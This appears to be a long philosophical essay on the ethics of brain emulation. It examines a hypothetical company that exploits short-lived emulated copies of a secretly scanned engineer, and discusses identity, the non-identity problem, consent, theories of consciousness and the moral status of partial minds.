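The practitioners are hardly neutral. McKenzie and colleagues recruited them through a conference and its speakers' networks, and acknowledge that people with careers or money in the field tend to be optimistic about it. The researchers also asked about an ideal emulation of the full brain, which version A is not. An earlier survey found that even among people interested in having themselves frozen, only about half thought an emulation would be them in the ways that matter.

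The philosophers' answers are harder to interpret. In the same survey, 43.7 per cent accepted or leaned towards a psychological view of identity, but only 27.5 per cent thought a person could survive as an emulation. Only 19.1 per cent favoured the biological view and 14.9 per cent the further-fact view. Some of the 54.2 per cent who called uploading death probably doubted that the emulation would have a mind at all, rather than thinking it would be a new person. Only a third of those asked favoured functionalism about consciousness, the view that a state is conscious because of the role it plays in a system, which would let suitable software have experiences.

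Emulation researchers have argued against the idea that scanning a brain kills its owner and leaves "just a copy". In *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, Wiley and Koene (2016) address people who accept that they would survive if surgeons gradually replaced their neurons with artificial ones. The surgeons could instead replace all the neurons at once, or scan the brain and build the same artificial brain on the other side of the room. The finished brain would be the same in all three cases. If neither the speed of the work nor the location of the new brain affects who someone is, then a patient who survives gradual replacement also survives scanning.

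The argument shows at most that a person survives both methods or neither. Someone who is sure that scanning kills could conclude that gradual replacement also kills, but more slowly. Wiley and Koene also compare physical brains that match atom for atom and set aside cases with more than one copy, whereas the company runs 1,000 programs with memories missing. Linssen and Koene go further and infer that an emulation preserves a person's identity because the data came from that person's brain. That doesn't follow, because a plaster cast also comes from a particular face, and the face doesn't survive in it.

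### "Without us you would not exist"

The company's best defence assumes that version A is somebody new. It applies the non-identity problem, which Parfit made famous.

1. An act wrongs someone only if it is bad for that person.
2. An act is bad for someone only if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been.
3. If the company had not scanned the engineer, version A would never have existed.
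4. Version A's life is worth living, so it is no worse off than if it had never existed.
5. Therefore, the company did not wrong version A by making it.

The opening premise is close to the "person-affecting intuition" described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, that a bad act must be bad for someone. The claim about existence is familiar from human reproduction. If your parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. Gregory Kavka, in *The Paradox of Future Individuals* (1982), called this the "precariousness" of existence. A government that squanders a country's resources also changes who meets whom and when they have children, so the people who inherit the damage would not have existed under a thriftier government.

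Whether version A's life is worth living depends on what its shifts are like. If they are miserable, the defence fails. But an instance might not know that its eight hours are its last, and might spend them absorbed in work the engineer always enjoyed.

The claim that version A could not have existed otherwise is weaker than it looks. Wolf argues in *Do Future Persons Presently Have Alternate Possible Identities?* that the criteria for who someone would have been in other circumstances are too vague to support this claim, and that the same child could have been born impaired or healthy. Many philosophers disagree about children, because they tie a person's identity to a particular sperm and egg. But an emulation comes from a scan, and the company could have asked the engineer's permission first and then scanned the same brain on the same afternoon. The data would have been practically identical,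 so it's hard to see why the emulation would have been somebody else. The company could also have started an instance from the same saved state and let it keep its memories, earn a wage and go on living.

The company can answer that the engineer might have refused, and that it would never have paid to make an emulation it could not use as it liked. Version A could have had a better life, but the company was not going to give it one.

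#### Kavka's slave child

Kavka devised a case that tests this answer, retold in the philosophy blog post *The Ethics of Procreation* (2010). To buy a $50,000 yacht, a couple agree to produce a child who will be another man's slave, knowing that they cannot get out of the contract once they sign it. The master turns out to be fairly enlightened, and the child grows up with a life worth living and does not wish that he had never been born.

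The argument that clears the company also clears the parents. Without the contract they would not have had this child, and he is glad to be alive. Someone who accepts the argument can still call the parents greedy, or blame them for supporting slavery, but must also accept that the slave himself has no complaint against them, which is very hard to believe.

The company's position is in one respect worse than the parents', because Version A could object within a minute of waking. Unlike a newborn, who has no opinion about slavery, it starts with the character of a grown man who may have hated taking orders.

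#### Which premise is false

James Woodward argued in 1986 that an act can wrong people without being bad for them. In his example, an airline refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race, and the plane he wanted to take crashes. The refusal saves his life but still wrongs him. Chambers, in *A Non-Solution to the Non-Identity Problem*, lists Woodward and Rahul Kumar among the philosophers who separate wronging from harming. Chambers also separates the two, but without appealing to violated rights or the duties of parents. The engineer who was secretly scanned is another example of someone wronged without being made worse off.

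Woodward's example explains how the company could wrong version A by forcing it to work, but not how making version A could wrong it. The airline's customer already existed and had a right to equal treatment before he reached the counter, whereas version A had no rights until it started running.

The company wronged version A by creating it, because it already knew what it was going to do to version A. A man who borrows money and promises to repay it on Friday, knowing he will have nothing by then, wrongs the lender when he makes the promise. Similarly, anyone who creates a person takes on duties to that person, and the company created version A intending to break them. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, argue that if humanlike artificial beings owe us their existence, we probably owe them more than we ordinarily owe strangers. The same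 reasoning applies to an emulation, so making version A gave the company special duties to it, even though the company says that version A should be grateful to its maker.

Bradley and Saad give further reasons why creating an emulation can be wrong when having a child is not. In their thought experiment, a company called OpenMind makes an emulation named Emma to sell her labour, foreseeing that it will harm her, mostly not for her own benefit. Parents can often say that raising a child is an important part of a good life, but a company has no life of its own and cannot give this justification. OpenMind also cannot easily appeal to a right to reproduce, since it thinks Emma is dangerous enough to restrict her own freedom to reproduce. A person can accept these reasons without thinking that people should stop having children.

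Other philosophers reject the premise that harming someone means leaving them worse off. Chambers names Seana Shiffrin, Elizabeth Harman and David Benatar among those who think that creating people can harm them. In Shiffrin's 1999 example, a rich man drops gold bars from a plane onto people whose consent he cannot get. One bar breaks a man's arm. The injured man admits that the gold more than makes up for it, but Shiffrin held that he still has a complaint. On her view, we may injure people without their consent to save them from something worse, but not merely to give them a bonus. Nobody needs rescuing from never having existed, so life would count as a bonus that version A receives along with its harms. The same reasoning applies to every child, and Shiffrin accepted that ordinary parenthood is morally more troubling than people suppose. Anyone who finds that implausible has better grounds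 for criticising the company.

Kavka's own answer was to extend Immanuel Kant's rule against treating people merely as means, so that it also forbids *creating* them merely as means. The slave child's parents break this rule, and so does the company. It is less clear that the motive alone wrongs anyone. The motive matters because of the treatment it leads to. Kings have had children to secure an heir, and farmers to get help with the harvest, and many of those parents loved their children. A good test is what the maker would do if the creature stopped being useful. A decent farmer still feeds a son who cannot work, whereas the company deletes every instance at the end of its shift and would delete it sooner if the designs were bad.

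If the company meant to treat version A well, these arguments would give much less reason to think that the company wronged version A by making it. Suppose a fertility clinic uses a man's sperm against his instructions, and a couple raises the child lovingly. The clinic wrongs the man, and it wrongs the couple if it deceived them, but it is doubtful that it wrongs the child by causing him to exist. Similarly, a company that stole the engineer's scan and then gave the emulation a free and happy life would wrong the engineer but, if the emulation is somebody new, perhaps not the emulation.

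If version A is the engineer, the defence fails, because he existed for decades before the scan. In the secret-scan case, he would otherwise have woken up in hospital and gone home. In the dying engineer's case, the company could claim to have prolonged his life, but that is a claim to have rescued him, not created him. Even if a treatment works, a doctor wrongs a competent patient by giving it without asking when there was time to ask.

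The company is therefore to blame whether or not version A is the same person as the original. If they are the same person, the company scanned version A without consent. If version A is a new person, the company created that person in order to exploit them.

### Paying for the wrong with pleasure

The company might try to make up for its treatment of version A by making it happy. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Hedonic Offsetting for Harms to Artificial Intelligence?*, considers this idea for artificial beings with humanlike thoughts and feelings, and his reasoning applies equally to emulations. Hedonic offsetting works like carbon offsetting, in which a passenger pays for trees to cancel a flight's emissions. A maker who plans to harm a conscious being gives it at least as much pleasure as harm. On the simple version of the idea, the maker has then done nothing wrong.

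Schwitzgebel objects that people don't accept this excuse from one another. He could not justify punching a colleague by pointing out that he had once supported a large pay rise for her. He then imagines Ana and Vijay, who give their child eight very happy years and then have him painlessly killed so that they can afford a boat. The happy years don't make the killing permissible.

A subtler version of offsetting allows the harm only when nobody could provide the benefit without it. Someone who cracks a man's ribs while restarting his heart does nothing wrong, because the man could not be saved otherwise. The company could argue that version A likewise could not have existed without being deleted. People sometimes defend killing well-treated farm animals this way, since the farmer would not have bred them except to sell the meat. Schwitzgebel doubts that the benefit and the harm are inseparable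 even there, because the farmer could still spare the animal. Ana and Vijay could not excuse killing their son by saying that they would never have had him without the option of killing him. An owner who deleted a humanlike being to save $15 a month could not use that excuse either. Once the being exists, its maker can keep it alive, whatever the maker planned beforehand.

He allows a modest version. A man who has done his neighbours a huge favour can perhaps let his party run until half past ten instead of ten. Likewise, a maker who had given an emulation a long and joyful life might fairly ask it to do a moderately unpleasant job, but Version A never gets such a life.

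Bradley and Saad raise three objections to using offsets to excuse Emma's treatment, one of them practical. Most buyers choose cheap meat over meat from animals that lived well, and a market in emulated labour would put similar pressure on sellers. That pressure could be strong. In version A, if every instance spent the first hour of its shift in bliss instead of working, the company would lose 100,000 of its 800,000 hours. At $50 an hour, that is $5 million, as much as the scan and emulation cost in the earlier example. The objection would be weaker if engineers could make an emulation joyful while it worked, because the joy would then cost almost nothing.

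They object in principle that offsets do not remove wrongs such as killing, deceiving or tormenting someone. They agree with Schwitzgebel that Emma's makers could not erase what they did by letting her enjoy video games for a few years. This is the most important of the three objections, and it would hold even if providing pleasure cost nothing. A strict utilitarian, who judges acts by their total effect on welfare, could reject it. But even a utilitarian would ask why the company didn't provide the pleasure without the harm, and would excuse the harm only if it achieved enough good elsewhere.

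The third objection is that a benefit to one person cannot make up for a wrong to another. A thief who robs you and gives a stranger a generous present has not repaid you. Similarly, a company that treated the finished version of Emma well would not compensate the earlier versions that it tormented and deleted during development. If version A's instances are separate persons, a party for Friday's instances would not compensate Monday's either.

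Offsetting also works only if pleasure can make up for whatever else a life lacks. Of the philosophers Bourget and Chalmers surveyed, 12.7 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that well-being consists only in pleasure or other experiences. More than three-quarters would refuse to enter an "experience machine", which would give them any experiences they liked but cut them off from real life. An instance that spent eight blissful hours designing circuits and then stopped might still have lost friends, projects and a future, which the company could not replace with more bliss.

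### Consent by committee

Nobody can ask an emulation for permission before it exists. Martine Rothblatt, an entrepreneur who writes about digital copies of people, offers two ways around this problem in *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically*, an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies.

One approach is to rely on the consent of the person scanned. Rothblatt holds that a "mindclone" and its original are the same person, so the original may authorise the copy much as he might authorise one or twenty-two plastic surgeries on his face. This would not justify what the engineer's employer did, because it never asked him. The view also has a problem when the original and the copy disagree. If the original engineer wants the emulation to keep running and the emulation wants to stop, a single person has both given and refused consent.

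The other is for a committee or guardian to consent on the emulation's behalf, as parents consent to experimental treatment for a newborn. Rothblatt requires that whoever consents have the patient's best interests in mind and not care mainly about the success of the experiment. She compares the committee to an institutional review board, which decides whether a study on human subjects may go ahead. But these boards do not normally consent for the people in the study. Researchers still have to ask each participant, or a representative such as a parent.

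Proxy consent also works differently for someone who does not yet exist. Parents who agree to treatment for a sick baby compare how he is likely to do with and without it. A committee deciding whether to create an emulation has no patient whose condition it could improve. It can refuse permission unless the emulation is likely to have a good life, which would be a valuable safeguard but is closer to licensing than to consent.

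Rothblatt's condition would rule out version A. Parents may enrol a sick newborn in a drug trial that could help him, but they may not send him to work in a factory. No guardian could honestly conclude that working for eight hours and then being deleted was in an instance's interests. A committee could not consent on the engineer's behalf either, since a competent adult can answer for himself. For the same reason, once version A is awake, the company has to ask for its consent if it understands its situation and nobody has edited it to agree.

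Rothblatt proposes to reduce the risk by building the emulation in stages. Engineers would first develop its reasoning, then add emotions that no self yet experiences, then add the person's memories and ways of thinking. They would connect these parts only at the end, through what she calls a consciousness bridge. A committee would approve a small, brief connection first and larger ones later, as regulators do with doses in a drug trial. If the instruments showed distress, engineers would put the emulation to sleep. She expects the first mindclones to arrive with little or no such protection, because regulators will not believe that software can feel anything.

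The plan works only if there is nobody to harm before the parts are connected. Rothblatt argues that nobody suffers pain when there is no self, yet she also writes that such pain "can hurt like hell". If it can, the committee would also have to review the earlier stages, when there is not yet a complete person to represent.

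## Which parts of a mind could be conscious when run alone

Whether the unconnected parts in Rothblatt's plan would feel anything depends on which parts they are and on what consciousness is. Researchers disagree so much about what consciousness is that two of them could examine the same program and reach opposite conclusions about whether it feels anything.

### Four ways an emulation can be partial

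An emulation can lack whole regions of the brain, as version B does. It can have every region but lack memories or faculties that an operator has suppressed, such as version A's personal memories. It can leave out physical detail. Linssen and Koene cite a 2008 technical roadmap that covered eleven levels of detail, from models that track individual molecules to models that describe a whole population of neurons with a single equation. An emulation can also run only some of the time, because its operator pauses it, resets it or deletes it after a shift.

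Version A has suppressed memories and runs intermittently. Version B lacks most brain regions and would probably also be coarse, since it has to fit on a computer that a weapon can carry.

Suppressing memories limits what a mind can think about, but there is little reason to expect it to remove consciousness. Clive Wearing, an English musician, lost most of his memories and the ability to form new ones after a brain infection in 1985. He could still play the piano, and he greeted his wife with joy whenever she came into the room. Running an emulation intermittently shortens its experiences, if it has any. While it is paused, the computer calculates nothing for it, so nothing is happening that could be an experience.

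It is harder to know whether an emulation is conscious when it lacks brain regions or physical detail, because the missing part might be the one that produces experience.

### What the leading theories imply

According to global workspace theory, the brain runs many specialised processes at once, most of them unconscious. Information becomes conscious when it is available across the system for reasoning, speech, memory and action. For example, a driver who notices a cyclist can brake and tell her passenger why. Neuroscientists who hold this theory think the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays a large role. They expect a brief surge of activity there, called ignition, about 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after something comes into view.

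Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory requires less for consciousness. Signals from the eye first sweep forward through the visual areas of the brain. Lamme holds that this sweep is unconscious, and that a person begins to see something only when later areas send signals back to earlier ones. On his theory, this doesn't require the frontal regions or the ability to report what she sees.

Higher-order theories require more. In David Rosenthal's version, a pain or a visual perception becomes conscious when the person has a thought about being in that state.

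Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory concerns how far a physical system influences itself as a whole. Phi (Φ) measures how much of this influence the system would lose if it were cut where the cut would do least damage. Phi is zero for a chain of parts that only pass signals forwards, because the later parts have no influence on the earlier ones that a cut could remove.

On biological views, which Ned Block has defended, consciousness depends on the particular machinery of living brains. That may include the way neurons turn electrical signals into chemical ones and back.

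Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, a critical paper on brain emulation, points out that the workspace and higher-order theories define conscious states by their function, which software could in principle reproduce. Recurrent processing theory can be read the same way if the feedback itself is what matters.

| Theory | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Global workspace | Conscious | Probably not, because what it sees reaches few other systems |
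| Recurrent processing | Conscious | Conscious of what it sees, if its visual areas keep their feedback connections |
| Higher-order | Conscious | Probably not, because it has no thoughts about its own states |
| Integrated information | Not conscious on an ordinary computer | Not conscious on an ordinary computer |
| Biological | Not conscious | Not conscious |

Version A is the simpler case because it has all the engineer's brain regions. It can reason, speak and notice that it is looking at a circuit diagram, even if it can't say where it learned to read one. Someone who thinks software can be conscious has little reason to doubt that Version A could be. An operator could perhaps avoid creating experience by running an instance for only a tenth of a simulated second, which would end before ignition, but that is too short to design a circuit.

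It is less clear what the theories imply about version B. Its visual information reaches the regions for spatial judgement and movement but not those for language, planning or long-term memory. On workspace theory, the answer depends on how many systems must share information before it becomes conscious, and the theory doesn't specify a number. On higher-order theories, it depends on whether any of the copied regions monitor the others.

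### Why some theories rule out emulations

Defenders of integrated information theory judge whether a system is conscious only by how its physical parts influence each other. In a living brain, a neuron acts directly on thousands of others. In an ordinary computer, an emulated neuron is a set of numbers in memory, and those numbers affect one another only when the processor fetches a few of them, works out a new value and writes it back. The circuits are the same whether the machine is running version A or payroll software. In "Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness" (2024), Findlay, Tononi and colleagues analyzed a simple computer simulating a network of four logical units. The computer reproduced the network's behavior but did not integrate information the way the network did.

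This argument does not cover chips whose physical components affect each other as neurons do. If the theory is true, the company could therefore start or stop version A's experiences by moving it to a different machine. Version A would produce the same designs and make the same complaints on both machines. The theory's defenders accept this consequence, but many other people consider it a reason to doubt the theory.

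#### Mandelbaum's objections

Mandelbaum claims only that nobody has ruled out the biological view. His most concrete objection to emulation is that a wiring diagram leaves out chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine, which can silence a whole circuit or change how a neuron fires. In the roundworm *C. elegans*, these chemicals act on every neuron and synapse. Drugs can put people to sleep or make them hallucinate, probably without changing the wiring. A copy of the wiring alone would therefore miss much of a person's psychology, whatever the truth about consciousness.

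He also describes an argument by Block based on an experiment George Sperling published in 1960. Sperling briefly showed people an array of letters, for example three rows of four. When asked to name as many letters as they could remember, they named three or four. But when a signal after the letters had vanished told them which row to report, they could name three or four letters from that row, whichever it was. Block concludes that they had consciously seen all twelve but could access only a few. If so, being conscious of something is different from having it available for report, and the workspace theory is false. A workspace theorist can reply that people saw most of the letters only vaguely, and that the signal came in time to make one row clearer.

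Mandelbaum's last worry is that an emulation without feelings might do nothing on its own. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so such an emulation might have no desires to act on. But if the software reproduces the firing that would have moved the engineer's fingers, it will produce circuit designs whether or not it feels anything. The company would get its designs even if Mandelbaum denied that the program *wants* to finish them. So version A's work does not prove that it is conscious.

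#### The functionalist reply

Functionalists, who define mental states by their roles, can accept the point about chemistry and emulate the chemistry too. Mandelbaum calls this position subneural functionalism and thinks it may be their best reply. He adds that it makes emulation much harder, since part of the appeal was not having to copy the finest details. *J. Phil. Critique of Ems*, a reply on the blog Overcoming Bias, calls two of his main claims true but long known and a third false. Not all emulation researchers assume that wiring is enough. Linssen and Koene list ion channels, gene regulation, the supporting cells called glia and dozens of signalling chemicals among the mechanisms that affect how neurons compute. The company could not easily make version A unconscious by leaving such chemicals out, because some of them also keep an engineer alert and interested in his work.

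*Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski 2022) quotes Tyler Bancroft's version of the general argument from physics that emulations could be conscious. Bancroft argues that brain cells obey physical laws, that mathematics can describe them to any desired precision, and that computers can solve the equations. Bancroft concludes that we have to take seriously the possibility of consciousness in simulated brains. A critic can accept every step and still object that simulating a brain may not produce consciousness, just as simulating a fire produces no heat. But a simulated pocket calculator really does add, so the dispute is over which of these cases consciousness resembles.

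David Chalmers gave a reason in 1995 to think consciousness is more like addition. Suppose surgeons replace a woman's neurons one at a time with devices that do the same job, and she goes on saying that the sunset is bright red. If her experience were fading, she would be badly wrong about it even though she was reasoning normally and had no other fault. Patients with Anton syndrome are wrong in this way, since they are blind but insist that they can see. But their brains are damaged, whereas the woman's works as it always did. A defender of integrated information theory can agree with Chalmers about devices wired up like neurons. But if the surgeons handed each neuron's job to a program on one ordinary computer, the defender would have to say that her experience disappeared without her noticing. That is a serious objection to the theory, though it doesn't refute it.

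### The 2025 test of two theories

Experiments might help to choose between the theories. A consortium known as Cogitate ran the largest direct test so far, published as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025). Advocates of both theories agreed beforehand what each one predicted and which results would count against it. Researchers committed to neither theory then collected and analysed the data.

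The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, each for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The researchers scanned 120 people with functional MRI, recorded the magnetic fields of another 102 people's brains, and used electrodes inside the skulls of 34 epilepsy patients. Workspace theorists predicted that the prefrontal cortex would carry information about what people saw, and that it would ignite when a picture appeared and again when it vanished. Integrated information theorists predicted that areas at the back of the brain would hold the information and stay synchronised with each other for as long as the picture lasted.

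Both theories had some success. A computer using the electrodes at the back of the brain could tell faces from objects with more than 95 per cent accuracy for roughly as long as the picture was visible. Using the prefrontal electrodes, it was about 70 per cent accurate, and only for 0.2 to 0.4 seconds.

The failed predictions were more informative. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted responses at both the start and end of a picture. They also gave no sign of which way a face was turned, though participants could see this clearly. At the back of the brain, 25 of 657 electrodes tracked how long a picture lasted, as integrated information theorists had predicted, but the lasting synchrony they also predicted did not appear. Information there about which way a face was turned faded after half a second, even when the face was still on the screen.

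The failed prediction about synchrony is weaker evidence against the theory than it seems, because only 12 electrodes lay in the earliest visual areas. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a later commentary, argues that the more important lesson is about the measurements rather than the theories. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) have since planned tests of the same theories in monkeys and mice, described in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

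None of this settles whether version A could feel anything. The experiment tested each theory's claim about where in the human brain consciousness occurs. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that theorists could change the location and keep their central claim about what consciousness is. The results bear more directly on version B, whose visual regions come from the back of the brain, where information about the pictures was richest and lasted longest. They weaken the argument that version B must be unconscious because it has little or no prefrontal cortex. But every participant had a whole brain, so the experiment could not show whether the back of the brain would have any experiences on its own.

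### What damaged and divided brains show

Patients who have lost parts of their brains, or the connections between them, are closer to version B. Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy in children by removing an entire hemisphere, and the children remain conscious.

Surgeons now more often leave the damaged hemisphere in the skull with its blood supply and cut its connections to everything else, an operation called hemispherotomy. The child lives with the other hemisphere working. The disconnected one can't produce speech or movement, so it has no way to report whether it feels anything.

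*Are There Islands of Awareness?* (Bayne, Seth and Massimini, 2020) suggests that a mind cut off from its body might still be conscious. It defines an island of awareness as a stream of consciousness that the senses do not shape and that cannot be expressed through movement. Some patients with severe Guillain-Barré syndrome come close to this condition, because inflammation of the nerves paralyses them completely and blocks much of the sensory input to the brain. Those who recover are often confused and forgetful, but some remember being vividly conscious, though in an altered state, while they were completely paralysed. An emulation could therefore be conscious without a body, running on an isolated computer, at least if the person scanned had already lived in a body.

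#### The disconnected hemisphere

Two early scanning studies found that the disconnected hemisphere kept much of its normal pattern of activity. In *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*, Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020) studied two children. A computer classifier matched their isolated hemispheres with the brains of patients in a minimally conscious state. But similar patterns of activity persist in coma and under general anaesthesia, so they are weak evidence of experience.

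Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, recorded electrical activity from the scalps of ten children while they were awake. Surgeons had disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven of them and a large part of one in the other three. The researchers compared recordings from before the operation with others made between seven months and almost three years afterwards. They measured how steeply the power of the signal falls as frequency rises, roughly

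P(f) ∝ 1/f^k

where P is the power at frequency f. A larger k means that slow waves dominate, as they do in deep sleep and under anaesthesia.

After surgery, k rose in the disconnected cortex of all ten children. Compared with recordings from 44 healthy children, it matched the deeper stages of sleep, and in nine of the ten it lay outside the range for wakefulness. In the connected hemisphere, k stayed within the waking range. Colombo and colleagues provisionally conclude that awareness in the isolated cortex is absent or reduced. They are right to be cautious, because in one large survey people woken from the deepest stage of sleep reported some experience about 30 per cent of the time, and people with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition, are conscious despite prominent slow waves.

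The connected hemisphere had lost all its links with the isolated one but kept its inputs from the thalamus and brainstem, deeper structures that help keep the cortex awake. Its activity did not slow significantly, so the isolated hemisphere probably entered its sleep-like state because it had lost those inputs.

That makes the study less reassuring for the makers of version B than it first appears. A sleeping cortex would be useless for guiding a weapon, so the company would have to replace the missing inputs with artificial ones. Bayne and colleagues distinguish two roles the deeper structures might play. They might only trigger consciousness, as lightning starts a forest fire, in which case artificial signals could trigger it too. Or they might be part of what consciousness consists of, in which case a cortex without them would feel nothing even if its activity looked like that of an awake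 one. Nobody knows which is right, and different structures may play different roles.

#### Children with almost no cortex

Björn Merker, in "Consciousness without a Cerebral Cortex" (2007), described children with hydranencephaly, a condition in which damage before birth destroys most or all of the cortex and fluid fills the space. He spent a week with five families and their affected children, aged ten months to five years. The children were awake and alert at times. They smiled and laughed, fussed when something upset them, and preferred some people, toys and tunes to others. Merker concluded that the upper brainstem can support a basic form of consciousness.

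His critics reply that smiling can happen without feeling, and that many of these children keep fragments of cortex. A brain that grows up without a cortex may also organise itself differently, so the children can't show what an adult's brainstem would do when run alone. Even so, their cases make it risky to assume that a program without a cortex isn't conscious. The upper brainstem also helps to turn the eyes and head towards a target, so the makers of a weapon controller might well include it.

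#### Split brains

Surgeons have also treated epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, a bundle of about 200 million fibres that joins the hemispheres. In the 1960s, Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga began testing patients who had had this operation. When they showed a patient a picture in the left half of her view, which goes to the right hemisphere, she would often say that she had seen nothing. Her left hand, which the same hemisphere controls, could still pick out the matching object. Many people concluded that the operation had left the patient with two minds.

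In 2017, Yair Pinto and colleagues challenged the view that disconnecting the brain's hemispheres creates two separate consciousnesses. Their two split-brain patients could report, in words or with either hand, that something had appeared anywhere in view, but they could not say whether items in the left and right halves matched. The researchers concluded that the patients had divided perception but a single consciousness. Other scientists suspect that one hemisphere was picking up cues from the other.

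A few fibres may be enough to keep the two hemispheres working together. Santander and colleagues reported in 2025 that the hemispheres of a patient who had kept about a centimetre of the corpus callosum still worked together almost normally, unlike those of patients with a complete cut. *Integrity of Corpus Callosum Is Essential for the Cross-Hemispheric Propagation*, a study of sleep in split-brain patients, found that even after a complete cut, patients still slept with both hemispheres at once, although slow waves spread less easily between them.

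Split-brain surgery leaves the two hemispheres sharing a brainstem and a body, but the operator of an emulation could delete every connection between the hemispheres and give each its own copy of the brainstem. Children who have lost a hemisphere remain conscious, which suggests that either hemisphere can support consciousness alone. If so, the operator might turn one subject into two without starting a second program.

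### Half conscious, or fully conscious of less

Version B has only part of a brain, but it may be wrong to call it partly conscious. Tim Bayne, Jakob Hohwy and Adrian Owen argue against describing consciousness in degrees in "Are There Levels of Consciousness?" (2016). Conscious states differ in several ways at once, although doctors often rank patients on a single scale from coma to full wakefulness. A dreamer may have vivid images and no idea where she is, while a drowsy passenger sees little but knows she is on a train, and neither is simply more conscious than the other. They also hold that to be conscious is to have a point of view, which a creature either has or lacks.

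Andrew Lee replies in "Degrees of Consciousness" (2023) that these objections fail. A property can come in amounts even if everything either has it or lacks it. An object either has mass or doesn't, yet a piano has more mass than a violin. Things that vary along several dimensions can still be compared, since one athlete can be faster, stronger and more agile than another. Lee concludes that whether consciousness comes in degrees depends on which theory of consciousness is true, but that most theories imply it does. Integrated information theory clearly does, since phi, its measure of integrated information, can be larger or smaller. On the workspace theory, ignition seems to be all-or-nothing, though the amount of information that takes part in it can vary.

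Even if Lee is right, a mind with a small amount of consciousness is still conscious. In "Borderline Consciousness" (2023), Schwitzgebel defends the stranger possibility of states that are neither definitely conscious nor definitely not. His argument is about animals, from humans down to the simplest, but it also works for an emulation. Suppose version A is conscious, and an operator deletes its neurons one at a time until none are left. Either a single neuron is conscious, or consciousness vanishes at one particular deletion out of 86 billion, or there is a stretch in which version A is neither definitely conscious nor definitely not. Schwitzgebel thinks the last option is the most believable.

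Opponents of the idea of borderline consciousness say they can't imagine a borderline experience, because any experience, however faint, seems to be definitely there. Schwitzgebel answers that asking people to imagine one is unfair, because whatever they imagine having from the inside will be a definite experience. His reply removes one objection to borderline cases but doesn't show that any particular emulation is one.

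Being half conscious in this sense is different from being fully conscious of less. Someone born blind has no visual experiences, but her other experiences are fully conscious. If version A is conscious, it is probably like her, but missing the engineer's past instead of sight. Version B could be conscious of even less, perhaps only of shapes, distances and movements, with no words for them and no idea that anyone was seeing them. It might also be a borderline case, or not be conscious at all. If it lacked the regions responsible for pain and emotion, it could be conscious without being sentient, which would affect what anyone could owe it.

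How much of the brain an upload includes does not determine whether it could be conscious. Most of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, yet a few people are born without one and are as conscious as anyone else.

### Testing an emulation's fidelity

A company can measure how closely an emulation resembles the person scanned, which Linssen and Koene call "fidelity". They propose testing it on two levels. Tests of the network would compare how often neurons fire, the intervals between spikes, how synchronized the neurons are, and how they respond to a stimulus. Tests of behaviour would include mazes, word tasks, puzzles that require planning, and questions about personal memories. The aim is to match the original, not to get a high score, so if the person was dyslexic, the emulation should be too.

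Linssen and Koene recommend testing the emulation straight after the upload, before its new circumstances change its personality and goals. They regard even a comprehensive set of tests as "necessary, but not sufficient" for judging fidelity, and there is no agreed set of tests or pass mark.

Such tests suit a complete emulation better than either of the company's products. Version A would fail questions about the engineer's life because the company designed it to. Version B could not take most of the tests because it has no language. The company could compare Version B's visual regions with the engineer's, but would need recordings of his brain at work, which a secret scan might not provide.

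High fidelity would not show that an emulation was conscious either. Linssen and Koene assume that a working emulation would have experiences, and they leave the objections to others. Doctors face a similar problem with patients who can't respond. One measure they can use is the perturbational complexity index, which is based on how complex the cortex's response is to a magnetic pulse. It has correctly identified people as conscious when they were dreaming or having experiences under the anaesthetic ketamine. Bayne and colleagues suggest using such measures on isolated brain tissue. In *Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?*, Cecconi, Laureys and Annen respond that researchers validated the measures by correlating them with ordinary signs of consciousness, which an isolated piece of brain cannot give.

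The problem is worse with software. An operator could send a simulated pulse through version A and record every neuron's response, far more precisely than any doctor could. If the emulation were accurate, the score would match the engineer's whether consciousness depends on what neurons do or on what they are made of, so the result would not help anyone choose between those views.

A company can save money by storing the strength of each synapse less precisely or by updating the emulation less often. Linssen and Koene warn that long time steps between updates can make neurons fire together artificially, and that running an emulation at low fidelity for a long time could damage it. Cheap emulations might even develop mental disorders that no human has had. A fidelity test could show that such an emulation no longer behaved like the engineer, but not whether it was suffering.

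## How much a partial mind counts

A company that knew an emulation was conscious would still have to work out how much the emulation mattered. A mouse is probably conscious, yet most people think killing an engineer is worse than killing a mouse. Version A has nearly everything the engineer had, and version B has very little of it.

### What gives anyone moral status

Utilitarians usually base moral status on sentience. Jeremy Bentham wrote in 1789 that the question about animals was whether they could suffer, not whether they could reason or talk. Version A includes the brain regions that produce pain, pleasure and emotion, so if it is conscious, it is almost certainly sentient. Version B might see without anything feeling good or bad to it. David Chalmers, in *Reality+* (2022), imagines "Vulcans" who think and perceive but never feel pleasure or pain, and holds that it would be monstrous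 to kill one for a trivial convenience. Unlike version B, however, his Vulcans have plans that death would cut short.

Immanuel Kant based moral status on rational agency, the ability to act for reasons and to judge whether they are good ones. Version A could decide that a circuit was unsafe and that it did not want to finish the design, while Version B steers towards a target and cannot judge whether it should. Someone who takes Kant's view might respect an agent like Version A even if it felt nothing.

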